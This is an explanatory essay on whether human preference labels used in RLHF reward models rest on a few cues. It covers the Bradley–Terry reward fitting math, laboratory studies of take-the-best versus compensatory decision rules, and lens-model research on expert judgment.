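# Are human preference judgments driven by a few cues, and what follows for reward learning

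## Preference data, reward models and three meanings of "a few cues"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks by scoring each response, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. The usual case for the method, given in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

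The language model ends up training on whatever annotators' choices depend on. An annotator comparing two long answers could weigh accuracy, completeness, tone, layout and much else, or could just choose the longer one. Psychologists call such properties cues. *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions* (Platzer and Bröder, 2012) gives the fat and sugar content of foods as examples. For a chatbot's response, a cue is any describable property that a judge could use, such as its length or whether it refuses the request. Researchers often suppose that a few cues largely determine these choices, but this can mean at least three things, which need different evidence and have different consequences.

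### How a choice becomes a label

NVIDIA's open dataset HelpSteer3-Preference has unusually full documentation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from logs of real chatbot use, had two of 17 models answer each prompt, and showed both answers to three to five annotators. Each annotator rated the pair on a six-point scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no option for a tie, and justified the rating in 10 to 50 words. More than 6,400 people took part. For each pair, the team kept the three scores that agreed most. They discarded the pair if those scores were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged and rounded them. The final dataset has 40,476 preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for the response the annotators preferred.

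Pairs can also be taken from rankings. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that made the method widely known, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. In either format the label is relative. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, with the chosen one only less wrong than the other.

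Labels also depend on the annotators' instructions. Wang and colleagues' NVIDIA guidelines list criteria in order of priority: overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, with length used only to break ties on all three. This comes close to a lexicographic rule, which checks cues in a fixed order and decides on the first one that separates the options. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* gives the example of a team leader who compares applicants on experience with the research topic and looks at the next skill only if they tie. (Take-the-best, a version for factual inference, orders the cues by how often each points to the right answer.) Under a compensatory rule, by contrast, advantages on some cues can outweigh a disadvantage on another. The NVIDIA guidelines are only partly lexicographic because their first criterion, overall helpfulness,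 summarizes everything else. An annotator could follow them faithfully and still weigh many considerations against each other before moving on to correctness.

### From labels to a reward

Almost all reward models start from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about how scores produce choices:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward, a single number for each response, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model by removing the last layer of a language model and training the rest to output one number. Training minimises a loss, which for one pair is

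loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is 0.69. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator picked B, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient a little more than twice as large. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same losses, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

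Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity that Ouyang and colleagues maximised on average was, in its basic form,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the probability that the language model now gives to the response and π₀ the probability that it gave before this stage of training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its size. The effect of all this can be large. When Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, against a reward model fitted to their English-language pairs, its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 demanding user prompts, went from 62.4 to 87.0.

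### Three claims

"Human preferences depend on a few cues" can mean any of the following.

- The attention claim: in any one judgment, the judge uses only a few cues.
- The weight claim: across the whole dataset, only a few cues carry weight.
- The prediction claim: a few cues are enough to predict most of the labels, whatever the judges were doing.

The weight claim has a standard mathematical form. Let the reward be a weighted sum of d listed features, r = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d. The reward weights are sparse if only k of them, far fewer than d, differ from zero. (Reinforcement learning has an unrelated term, "sparse rewards", for rewards that come rarely.)

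Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose an annotator decides every pair on a single cue, but uses a different cue for each kind of prompt, such as whether code runs, whether a recipe's quantities make sense, or whether a condolence note sounds sincere. Suppose also that there are fifty equally common kinds of prompt and that the cues vary independently. The attention claim is clearly true, because the annotator uses only one cue per decision. But all fifty cues carry equal weight, and someone who knew only three of them could predict 6% of the choices with certainty and would have to guess the rest, for an accuracy of 53%.

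Now suppose that a large pool of annotators all care about the same three cues, and that each annotator also likes or dislikes 24 other features, such as emoji, jokes and bullet points. Everyone gives all 27 equal weight. Half the pool likes each of the 24 features and half dislikes it, independently of the others. These tastes cancel across the pool, so a fitted reward has only three non-zero weights and the weight claim holds. But every annotator used all 27 cues, and the three shared cues predict the labels poorly. If each cue favours one response or the other at random, the three together predict about 62% of the labels correctly, and adding other cues doesn't improve on that unless we know which annotator gave each label.

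The prediction claim can be true even when annotators use many cues. Suppose a conscientious annotator checks twenty-five aspects of quality and picks the response that wins on more of them. If the longer response has a 60% chance of winning on each aspect, independently of the others, then always predicting that the annotator will pick the longer response will be right about 85% of the time. All twenty-five cues affected the annotator's judgment, and length was not one of them. This case is the most likely to mislead, because a one-cue predictor with 85% accuracy is easily mistaken for a finding about how people judge.

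*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) starts with an attention claim but then assumes a weight claim. It says preferences are "driven by only a small set of critical factors in a given context", and gives the example of a user who chooses a smartphone on price, camera quality and interface design. This example describes one person making one kind of decision. The paper then assumes that a single set of reward weights, with at most k of them non-zero, governs every comparison in the dataset. That follows only if different people in different contexts use mostly the same cues, and the smartphone example is not evidence that they do.

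### One person and a pool

Reward models usually train on labels pooled from many annotators, so the difference between how one person chooses and how the pool chooses matters in practice. Suppose three annotators each use one cue. One picks the response with fewer errors, another the shorter response, and the third the friendlier one. Each labels a third of the pairs, and the three cues vary independently. In a quarter of the pairs, all three cues favour the same response, so it is chosen whoever labels the pair. In the other three quarters, two cues favour one response and the third favours the other, so the response favoured by two cues is chosen two times out of three.

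A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to these labels gives all three cues the same weight, about 0.95 if each cue is coded as +1 or −1 according to which response it favours. It predicts that annotators will choose the response favoured by more cues in 72% of split pairs (the true rate is 67%) and 95% of unanimous pairs (the true rate is 100%). The pooled reward therefore uses three cues, although each annotator uses only one. It is also compensatory, since two cues together outweigh the third, although no annotator traded one cue against another. Its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. If the data identified the annotators, a one-cue rule for each of them would predict every label.

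Pooling annotators' preferences can also produce patterns that no reward fits. Suppose the annotator who looks for the fewest errors ranks three responses A, B, C, the one who prefers short responses ranks them B, C, A, and the one who prefers friendly responses ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the pooled preferences form a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry model cannot capture cyclic preferences. In this example, its best fit gives all three responses the same score.

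Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs of their labelers agreed about 73% of the time. They also split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The small drop shows that the groups resembled each other, but it is weaker evidence about individuals. Each group was a mixture, and a model trained on one mixture will predict the choices of a similar one even if the members of each judge on quite different cues. Movva and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They fitted separate weights for each annotator in one dataset, which improved prediction. Cleaning a dataset can hide such differences. The NVIDIA team dropped outlying scores and strongly contested pairs, which will have removed plain mistakes but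 also many disagreements between annotators who relied on different cues.

### Good reasons and stand-ins

None of the three claims implies that people judge badly. An annotator who looks only at whether the answer is correct uses one cue, and for a factual question it may be the right one. The worry is about cues that people use in place of a good reason, such as a confident tone. A reader who cannot check the facts may take confidence as a sign of accuracy, which it often is.

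Suppose that in 800 of 1,000 pairs the more confident response is also the more accurate. An annotator who checks the facts and an annotator who judges by tone will give the same label on those 800 pairs and opposite labels on the other 200. Only those 200 pairs can show which cue the labels depend on. If the dataset contains few such pairs, a reward model may learn to score tone even when every annotator was checking facts, because tone is easier to detect in the text. Tone is then a spurious cue, one that predicts the labels without being part of what makes a response better.

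Many cues are hard to sort this way. Length, for example, is a fair sign of quality when the longer answer covers something the shorter one left out, but it is spurious when the extra text is padding. The known biases of preference data that Lambert lists include length, formatting, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and the undue influence of a response's opening words. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct in training.

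### What evidence would bear on each claim

To test the prediction claim, researchers can fit a model on a few cues and compare its accuracy on fresh pairs with that of a model that reads the whole text, and with the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Movva and colleagues report that across seven datasets, a small number of features that people can interpret account for most of the signal that predicts the labels. However, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found that over 42 prediction tasks in creative domains, a full model matched human preferences more closely than did criteria that can be put into words. The two findings are compatible, since people may be able to interpret a feature that a program has found even if they would not have named it themselves. Some labels may be impossible to predict. *RLHF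 May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about material on which annotators were inconsistent. The coders could think of no such preference about a reply that offered help in response to a bare "Hello".

Accuracy alone does not establish the weight claim. Testing it also requires estimating weights for a long list of features, then showing that the discarded features add nothing to predictions on new pairs and that the remaining ones keep their weight when correlated features are held fixed. The result will depend on which features are listed. It also helps to know who gave each label, because a weight of zero can mean that people don't care about a feature or that their opposing preferences cancel out. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour informality and jokes, while the annotators of two other datasets mark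 them down. Merging the datasets would shrink the weight on jokes, even though few of the people who gave the labels were indifferent to them.

Even a perfect model of the pooled labels would do little to settle the attention claim. The useful evidence is about individual judgments: which information a person looks at before deciding, how the same person chooses across many pairs in which cues conflict, and whether the choice changes when an experimenter alters only one cue.

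The number of reasons annotators give for a preference seems to depend a good deal on how much room they have to give them. Wang and colleagues searched the NVIDIA justifications for keywords tied to five attributes, and found correctness in 49.4%, coherence in 49.5%, verbosity in 31.2%, helpfulness in 16.5% and complexity in 9.2%. That is roughly 1.6 attributes per justification, which could suggest that annotators judge by a few cues. But the same count gives about 2.4 for the dataset's predecessor, whose guidelines did not limit annotators to a sentence or two and whose justifications were more than twice as long. Asking for reasons may also change the judgment, since Spangher and colleagues report that putting a preference into words shifts it away from its tacit part. Annotators who must justify every choice, as the NVIDIA annotators did, may therefore lean towards cues that are easy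 to name.

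## Laboratory experiments on how many cues people use

Chatbot datasets are hard to use for measuring how many cues a person uses in one judgment, because nobody has a list of the cues in a long answer. Psychologists avoid this problem by choosing the cues themselves. In a typical experiment, participants choose between two shares or two diamonds, each described by four to eight yes-or-no cues. Different decision rules lead to different choices over a hundred or so pairs, so researchers infer the rule from the choices.

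### Three rules and one pair of shares

Much of this work tests take-the-best, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein set out in 1996. Newell and Shanks, in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003), break it into three steps:

1. Search: look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid. A cue's validity is the probability that it points to the right option, among pairs that differ on it.
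2. Stop: end the search at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Decide: choose the option which that cue favours.

(Before any of this, someone who recognises only one of the two options simply picks it.)

The usual alternatives are both compensatory strategies. In weighted adding, the judge multiplies each cue value by the cue's importance, adds these up for each option and chooses the option with the higher total. In equal-weight tallying, the judge just counts the cues that favour each option.

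Here are two shares described on the four cues that Newell and Shanks used, with the validities they set:

| Cue | Validity | Share A | Share B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive price trend | 0.80 | yes | no |
| Financial reserves | 0.75 | no | yes |
| Invests in new projects | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Established company | 0.69 | no | no |

Someone using take-the-best looks at the price trend, sees that the shares differ, and buys A without looking further. Someone who tallies buys B, by two points to one. Weighted adding also gives B the higher score, 1.45 to 0.80, if the validities serve as weights. If the cues are independent, A has only a 36% chance of being the more profitable share, so take-the-best leads to the worse bet on this pair.

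But the result for weighted adding depends on the weights. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, A would score 8 and B would score 6. Each of these weights is larger than the sum of the later ones, so a person who added up all the cues with these weights would make the same choice as a user of take-the-best on every possible pair, and an experimenter could not distinguish the two people from their choices alone.

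### Working back from choices to rules

Take-the-best and weighted adding usually lead to the same choice, even when the cues have fairly equal weights. In *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, Pachur (2022) calculated that, with the weights in his experiments, the two rules give the same answer for 92.4% of all possible pairs with four cues and 83.7% with eight. An experimenter who wants to know which rule people use therefore has to choose the pairs carefully.

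Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, describe a design with three types of pair. In the first, all three rules lead to the same choice. In the second, like the shares above, take-the-best disagrees with the other two. In the third, tallying gives a tie, while take-the-best and weighted adding favour the same option. Suppose a participant sees 30 pairs of each type and follows weighted adding without error. Sixty of the 90 choices (67%) will match take-the-best, a rule the participant never used. A researcher who only counted matches would find agreement well above the 50% expected from guessing.

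A better method is to assume that someone who follows a rule slips equally often on every type of pair, and to find the rule that makes the actual choices most probable. If the participant above used take-the-best, their error rate would have to be 0% on two types of pair and 100% on the third, which doesn't look like random slips. But one rule on the researcher's list will always fit best, even if the participant used none of them.

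Moshagen and Hilbig show that the standard method can credit people with a rule they don't use when their actual rule isn't on the list of candidates. They simulated 1,000 judges who went through the cues until one option had three points in its favour, and who made errors 10% of the time. The standard method classified 43% of them as weighted adders and 42% as users of take-the-best, nearly always with respectable statistical support. Luck probably decided which label each judge got, because these judges guess on the pairs where take-the-best and weighted adding conflict. Moshagen and Hilbig propose discarding any rule that fits the data badly before comparing the rest. This correctly left 95.5% of the simulated judges unclassified, but it also rejected between 6% and 10% of judges who did use a rule on the list.

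The example matters for the attention claim because a judge who stops at three points uses only a few cues. A study that tests only one-cue and all-cue rules cannot identify such a judge.

### When cues cost money

Bröder (2000), in *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic*, ran four experiments, and in every condition a substantial number of participants departed from take-the-best. In the later experiments, participants played stockbrokers who could buy cues about two companies. Newell and Shanks report that about 65% used take-the-best when information was expensive and about 15% when it was cheap or free. Bröder had also told participants the cues' validities and made them buy the cues in order of validity, which favors take-the-best, but about a third still did not use it at the high price.

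Newell and Shanks had participants practise on 60 pairs of shares with all four cues showing, then gave them 120 pairs with the cues hidden. Participants could buy the hidden cues in any order for a penny each. In the first experiment, half of the 16 participants earned 5p for a correct prediction and half earned 10p. The 5p group bought 1.36 cues per pair on average, and in 15% of the cases where they bought anything, they kept buying after finding a cue that separated the shares. The 10p group bought 2.54 cues per pair and kept buying in 64% of such cases. The 5p group's average was low partly because some of its members guessed on most trials without buying anything. Only one of the 16 searched and stopped more or less as take-the-best requires. Most hadn't worked out which cues were best.

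So in the second experiment Newell and Shanks told 12 new participants the order of usefulness. Most then searched in the right order, but they bought unnecessary cues on 44% of trials. Some explained afterwards that a share could have every cue in its favour and still lose, and that this left them unwilling to trust a single cue. The third experiment, with 24 people, removed the element of chance, so that the share with the better cues always won. These were about the best conditions for take-the-best that anyone could arrange, and 11 of the 24 both searched in the right order and rarely bought more than they needed. (Newell and Shanks give a figure of 75%, which appears to count only the 16 people who had learned the order.)

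Participants who kept buying cues earned less. Buying every cue on every trial could earn at most £1.20, compared with about £3.50 for take-the-best and about £3.00 for blind guessing. One participant who bought every cue finished with 75p, while another who never bought an unnecessary cue finished with £3.47, even though both were right 91.6% of the time.

The most useful result for annotation comes from eight pairs in the third experiment on which take-the-best gives the wrong answer. While buying cues, 11 of the 24 participants followed take-the-best on all eight. When they later saw the same pairs on paper with every cue filled in, only two did. The paper version always came second, so the extra experience may explain some of the change. Still, the same people were judging the same pairs, and most of those who had seemed to rely on one cue stopped doing so once the other cues were free.

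Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, review a decade of such experiments from their two laboratories. Across 11 experimental conditions, the use of take-the-best rose with its payoff relative to weighted adding (a correlation of 0.83). People seem to want all the information at first and to learn only gradually that they can leave some out. In one study, 38% of participants kept paying for a useless cue. People also formed habits quickly. When the payoffs changed after 80 trials, most kept the rule they had settled on, and a hint about the change helped very little.

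Bröder and Newell were also surprised to find that distraction made people less likely to use take-the-best when the cues were on screen. If adding up cues takes effort, distraction should have had the opposite effect. In a task where take-the-best paid slightly better, 60% of undistracted participants used it, compared with only 26% of those who had to count the nines in a stream of digits at the same time. Most of the distracted participants used all the cues instead. Bröder and Newell conclude that combining a handful of cues on a screen is easy, and that the hard part is working out which rule suits the task. When participants had to recall the cues from memory, distraction made them more likely to use take-the-best.

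### When everything is on the screen

Annotators have both responses in front of them and don't have to buy cues, so the experiments closest to their situation are those that show all the information at once. Pachur found 28 such experiments, in which the proportion of participants who used a noncompensatory rule such as take-the-best ranged from 0% to 81%. Studies near the bottom of that range tended to use few cues and simple symbols, often plus and minus signs, while those near the top tended to use more cues and describe each in its own terms. In one study near the top, airport customs officers read short profiles of passengers, with details such as age, flight origin and amount of luggage, and decided whom to search. Take-the-best described almost two thirds of the officers better than a compensatory rule did.

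Pachur suspected that the number of cues was responsible. People can take in up to about four objects at a glance and have to count beyond that. He asked 80 participants to pick the more valuable diamond in each of 120 pairs, with the importance of every cue printed beside it. Among those who saw four cues, 12.5% used take-the-best, compared with 45% of those who saw eight. The share was 60% in the hardest condition, where each of the eight cues also had its own pair of symbols. In a second experiment, 160 people received more training and could take breaks. The shares fell to 1.25% with four cues, 10% with eight, and 12.5% in the hardest condition.

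Use of take-the-best increased with the number of cues in both experiments, but the size of the effect is unclear. Pachur offers several reasons for the drop, including the extra training and a different pool of participants. The pairs also changed. With eight cues, take-the-best and weighted adding predicted different choices for all 120 pairs in the first experiment but for only 18 in the second, which makes it harder to tell which strategy each participant used.

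People who kept adding with eight cues were slow and made frequent errors. In the second experiment, weighted adders took a median of 4.5 seconds with four cues and 13.3 seconds with eight, and the estimated error rate among users of compensatory rules rose from 8% to 29%. Pachur also tested a version of weighted adding that used only the four most important of the eight cues, and it fit the choices of some participants, especially in the second experiment. These people weighed several cues against each other and ignored the rest, a strategy that neither standard label describes.

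In *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) made the cues harder to add up. Their 54 participants compared job candidates scored from 1 to 9 on three, four or five attributes, and had three to five seconds to choose. Participants knew how much each attribute was supposed to count. They typically answered in about 1.5 seconds and picked the candidate with the higher weighted total 84% of the time. The researchers classified between 63% and 69% of them as weighers, depending on the number of attributes. In a second sample of 63 people, the share of weighers was 51% with three attributes and 40% with four.

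The remaining participants chose as if only the most important attribute counted. But they were slower and less confident when the weighted total favored a different candidate, even after Atun and colleagues controlled for how far apart the candidates were on the main attribute. So these participants had evidently taken in the other scores too.

The weighers might also have been another kind of one-cue judge, who picks a single attribute at random for each choice, with important attributes more likely to come up. Atun and colleagues showed by simulation that the regressions researchers commonly use to study judgment would give this person much the same weights as someone who weighs everything. Response times can distinguish the two. If one candidate is far better on some attributes and far worse on others, a one-attribute judge has an easy decision whichever attribute comes up and should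 answer quickly, but the decision is no easier for a weigher. The participants classified as weighers were no faster on these pairs, which is good evidence that they were combining the scores.

### Preferences without a right answer

Most of these experiments concern inference. One share really is more profitable than the other, and how well each cue predicts profitability is a matter of fact. But a voter who cares only about a candidate's experience is expressing a preference, and isn't making a mistake by ignoring everything else. No experimenter can say in advance how that voter should rank the cues. Annotation involves both inference, such as whether a response has its facts right, and preference, such as whether its jokes are welcome.

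*Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* (Banavar and Bansak, 2026) studied preferences in 3,762 American adults. Participants chose which of two immigrants to admit, which of two Senate primary candidates to vote for, and which of two climate policies to adopt, 30 times each. A table described each option on six attributes, each with two possible values. The statistical model estimated how much each person cared about each attribute and which value they preferred, while also inferring their decision rule. In the first of two experiments, when the options differed on all six attributes, take-the-best was the best description of 53.7% of participants and weighted adding of 29.8%. When the options matched on one to three attributes, so that a participant's favourite attribute sometimes couldn't decide the choice, the figures were 44.6% and 39.9%.

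That is much more take-the-best than in Pachur's second experiment, even though all the information was again on the screen. One likely reason is that Pachur's participants saw fairly even importance weights, which gave them no reason to let one cue dominate, whereas voters can care far more about one attribute than the others. Such unequal weights raise the same problem as the 8, 4, 2, 1 weights. When Banavar and Bansak simulated people who weighed all six attributes but gave one overwhelming weight, their method classified them as users of take-the-best. They point out that the real participants classified this way answered faster than the weighers, and that only their response times changed when some attributes matched. Both findings fit a rule that stops early, but Banavar and Bansak do not claim to have observed the mental process itself.

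Which account is right may not matter much for reward learning, because either way a single attribute decides most of a person's choices. It matters more that the attribute differed from person to person. On average, Americans in such surveys prefer refugees to economic migrants and skilled migrants to unskilled ones. Banavar and Bansak's results suggest that these averages mostly reflect some respondents deciding on compassion and others on economics, rather than each respondent balancing the two. A reward learned from such pooled choices has several weights even though each judge used one cue. Between two thirds and three quarters of participants also changed rules from one topic to another, so the rule wasn't a fixed trait.

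The way a researcher asks for a preference also affects how many attributes go into it. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic showed this in 1988, in *Contingent weighting in judgment and choice*. In one problem, people considered two road-safety programmes, one of which prevented more deaths but cost more. Most people asked to choose picked the programme that saved more lives. Others matched the programmes instead, filling in a missing cost so that the two would be equally good. Their answers mostly implied that the cheaper programme was better. The attribute people regard as most important counts for more when they choose than when they match or rate the options, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called the prominence effect.

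Banavar and Bansak's second experiment supports the same conclusion. Some participants had to rate each option from 1 to 7 as well as choose between them, and fewer of these people used take-the-best on each of the three topics. More of them weighed or tallied cues, but more also seemed to answer at random, perhaps because the extra work bored them. The experiment isn't a direct test of the prominence effect, since everyone still made choices.

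Preference pairs are choices, so the prominence effect should apply to them. "Prominent" here means important to the judge, not conspicuous on the page. If annotators think correctness matters most, they should rely on it more when choosing between responses than when scoring each one separately. This isn't necessarily bad, but it would make the fitted reward understate how much they care about everything else.

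### From listed cues to long texts

When an annotator compares two long answers, both texts are in full view, as the diamonds were, but most of the cues are not. Anyone can see at a glance that one response is longer or has more bullet points, but finding out whether its third paragraph is true could take ten minutes. Some cues are therefore immediately visible, as on Newell and Shanks's sheet of paper, while others take time to obtain, as on their screen. Their results suggest that annotators will use the visible cues whether or not they need them, and will often go without the ones that take time.

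An annotator using take-the-best would check the most valid cue first, however much effort that took. Bröder and Newell describe an experiment in which several participants instead appeared to go through cues in the order they came to mind and stop at the first that distinguished the options. An annotator who did the same with two chatbot answers might choose by length or layout and never check accuracy. This is a guess based on experiments with short lists, since none of the experiments above used long texts.

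Two other features of long texts probably favour simple rules. First, by the end of the second answer, the annotator has to recall much of the first. Pachur cites an experiment in which 44% of participants used take-the-best when they recalled the cues, compared with 20% when they could see them. Second, the annotator has to pick the cues out of the text. In a study by Bergert and Nosofsky, people judged which of two pictured insects was more poisonous from features such as legs and antennae, and most ended up relying on a single feature. Atun and colleagues think this happened partly because participants had to find each feature in the picture and learn from feedback what it meant, whereas participants in their own study had numbers in a table.

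These percentages can't be used to estimate what fraction of annotators are one-cue judges, because they vary too much with the number of cues, the price of seeing a cue and the choice of pairs. In these experiments, a person who "uses all the information" uses four cues, or at most eight, because no more are available. A long answer might have hundreds of describable properties, so an annotator who weighed four of them against each other would count as a compensatory judge in the laboratory but as a few-cue judge by the standards of the attention claim. The finding that most people can and do combine several cues is therefore evidence against one-cue judgment, but it leaves few-cue judgment quite plausible. If anything, the slow and error-prone adding in Pachur's eight-cue conditions makes it hard to believe that annotators systematically weigh dozens of cues.

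Researchers also can't simply run the same classification methods on preference datasets. The methods need a complete list of cues and many pairs in which the cues conflict. In real responses the list is open-ended, and good properties tend to occur together, so the longer answer is often the more complete one. The annotator's true rule is also very unlikely to be among the few a researcher compares, and Moshagen and Hilbig found confident misclassification when the true rule was left out. Atun and colleagues needed response times to rule out a judge who used one attribute at a time, but a dataset that stores only which response won doesn't include response times.

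## Statistical models of expert, consumer and moral judgments

The laboratory experiments compared people with a short list of candidate rules. An older line of research collects a judge's decisions, such as a doctor's diagnoses, and looks for the formula that best reproduces them, without trying to name the rule the judge follows. This approach is closer to what a reward model does, and some of the studies used working experts and real cases.

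### Reading weights off a judge's decisions

Psychologists call the basic technique policy capturing. Suppose an admissions tutor rates 100 applicants, and each file contains a school grade, a test score and a score for the references. A researcher puts the three cues on a common scale and runs a regression:

rating = β₁ × grade + β₂ × test score + β₃ × references + error

Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.02 would suggest that the tutor relies mainly on grades, gives some weight to the test and ignores the references. The tutor doesn't have to explain anything, which is useful if people are poor at describing how they decide.

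However, the weights are averages over all 100 decisions. Karelaia and Hogarth point out in *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) that a single set of weights per person cannot capture someone who switches between cues from case to case. If nearly all the weight falls on one or two cues, that is fairly good evidence that the tutor uses few cues per decision. But evenly spread weights don't show whether the tutor uses many cues in each decision or a few that change from case to case.

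Where there is a right answer, researchers can run a second regression, with the truth in place of the judge's rating. Comparing the two gives the lens model, which takes its name from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of a judge seeing the world through a lens made of cues. The lens model equation splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

- r_a, or achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
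- R_e is how well a linear formula can predict the truth from the cues.
- R_s is how well a linear formula can predict the judge from the same cues. Researchers usually read it as the judge's consistency.
- G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge weights the cues roughly as the task requires.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive when the judge knows something useful that is missing from the list of cues, or combines the cues in a non-linear way that happens to be right.

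Karelaia and Hogarth pooled five decades of these studies. Their published meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 task environments from 86 papers. The averages that follow come from the 2007 working paper, which had 259 environments from 78 papers, so the published ones may differ a little. Mean achievement was 0.55, with G at 0.81, R_e at 0.79, R_s at 0.80 and C at 0.05. Putting the last four into the equation gives 0.51 + 0.02 = 0.53, about what it should be. (The average of a product needn't equal the product of the averages.)

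An R_s of 0.80 means that a linear formula accounts for about 64% of the variation in a typical judge's decisions. The rest includes the effects of unlisted cues, non-linear rules and inconsistency. The Brunswik Society (2025) notes that people given identical cues often make different judgments.

Replacing a judge with the formula fitted to that judge should improve accuracy, because the formula applies the judge's weights consistently. The formula's expected accuracy is roughly G × R_e, which averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, examined 31 studies with 1,151 participants and found that the formulas do even better after corrections for measurement error. A reward model is a similar formula fitted to a pool of annotators, so it could well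 be more reliable than any of them, but it would also keep any errors in their weights.

### What happens when there are more cues

Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges matched the task less well when it had more cues. Mean G was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. Achievement was 0.63 with two cues, 0.55 with three and 0.51 with more than three. Consistency was unrelated to the number of cues. Judges with many cues therefore seem to apply a worse policy just as consistently.

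We would expect this if people ignored some of the cues, but also if they used every cue and got the weights wrong, and the averages don't distinguish between the two. The comparison is also between different studies, whose tasks differed in more than the number of cues. Only 15% of the tasks with many cues had uncorrelated cues, compared with 80% of the three-cue tasks. A later project, *Effect of Cue Cardinality, Cue Representation and Judgment Options on Human Judgments*, varied the number of cues in controlled experiments and found no evidence that it affected people's judgments.

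The meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt that people naturally rely on one cue. Judges did best in tasks where all cues were equally important (mean achievement 0.66) and worst where each cue outweighed all the lesser ones combined (0.51), although take-the-best should do well in those tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people expect the world to be simpler and more even than it is, and that relying heavily on one or a few cues takes expertise. They mention studies in which experts used surprisingly little information. This fits the laboratory finding that people at first want all the information and only slowly learn to ignore some of it.

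In most of these tasks, the researchers gave judges the cue values. In others, judges had to work them out for themselves, as annotators do when they read two long answers. Among tasks with more than three cues, achievement was 0.62 when judges had to find the cues and 0.46 when they were given them. Across all tasks, C was also higher when judges had to find the cues (0.13 compared with 0.03), which Karelaia and Hogarth take to mean that judges used information missing from the researchers' models. Models that predict preference labels from a list of features will probably also miss information that annotators use.

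None of this shows how many of fifty cues a judge would use, because judges in most of the studies had only two or three.

### Why a crude formula can predict a complicated judge

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that the exact weights in a linear formula often matter very little. He called a model "improper" if its weights are guessed or set equal rather than chosen to best fit the data. He presented evidence that even improper models predict numerical outcomes better than expert intuition does, and that equal weights are quite robust.

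One of Dawes's examples is a formula that subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex, and predicts a happy marriage if the result is positive. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, reports a dataset in which all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The formula is right for 40 of the 42 couples, but that does not mean a marriage consists of two variables.

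Equal weights can even beat fitted ones. In a passage of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that Cook discusses on his blog, Daniel Kahneman summarizes Dawes as saying that a formula with equal weights will probably predict new cases about as accurately as the regression that was optimal in the original sample. The regression weights partly fit chance patterns in that sample, which equal weights avoid because they aren't estimated from it.

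The same arithmetic applies to predicting a person's choices. The table shows how often a formula picks the same option as a judge who chooses by a different method. It covers many hypothetical pairs of options that differ on several cues, with the differences following a bell curve.

| What the judge does | What the formula does | Agreement, cues uncorrelated | Agreement, cues correlated at 0.5 |
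|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs three cues 3, 2 and 1 | Weighs all three equally | 88% | 94% |
| Weighs three cues 3, 2 and 1 | Uses only the top cue | 80% | 86% |
| Uses only the top cue | Weighs all three equally | 70% | 80% |
| Weighs three cues 3, 2 and 1 | Uses only a fourth cue, which the judge ignores | 50% | 70% |

(If ρ is the correlation between the judge's total and the formula's, they agree on a share 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of the pairs. In the first row, with correlated cues, ρ is 0.98.)

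When the cues are positively correlated, every wrong formula looks more accurate. The option that is better on one cue is usually better on the others too, so it hardly matters to the prediction which cue the judge used. In the last row, the formula gets 70% of the choices right using a cue that had no influence on any of them.

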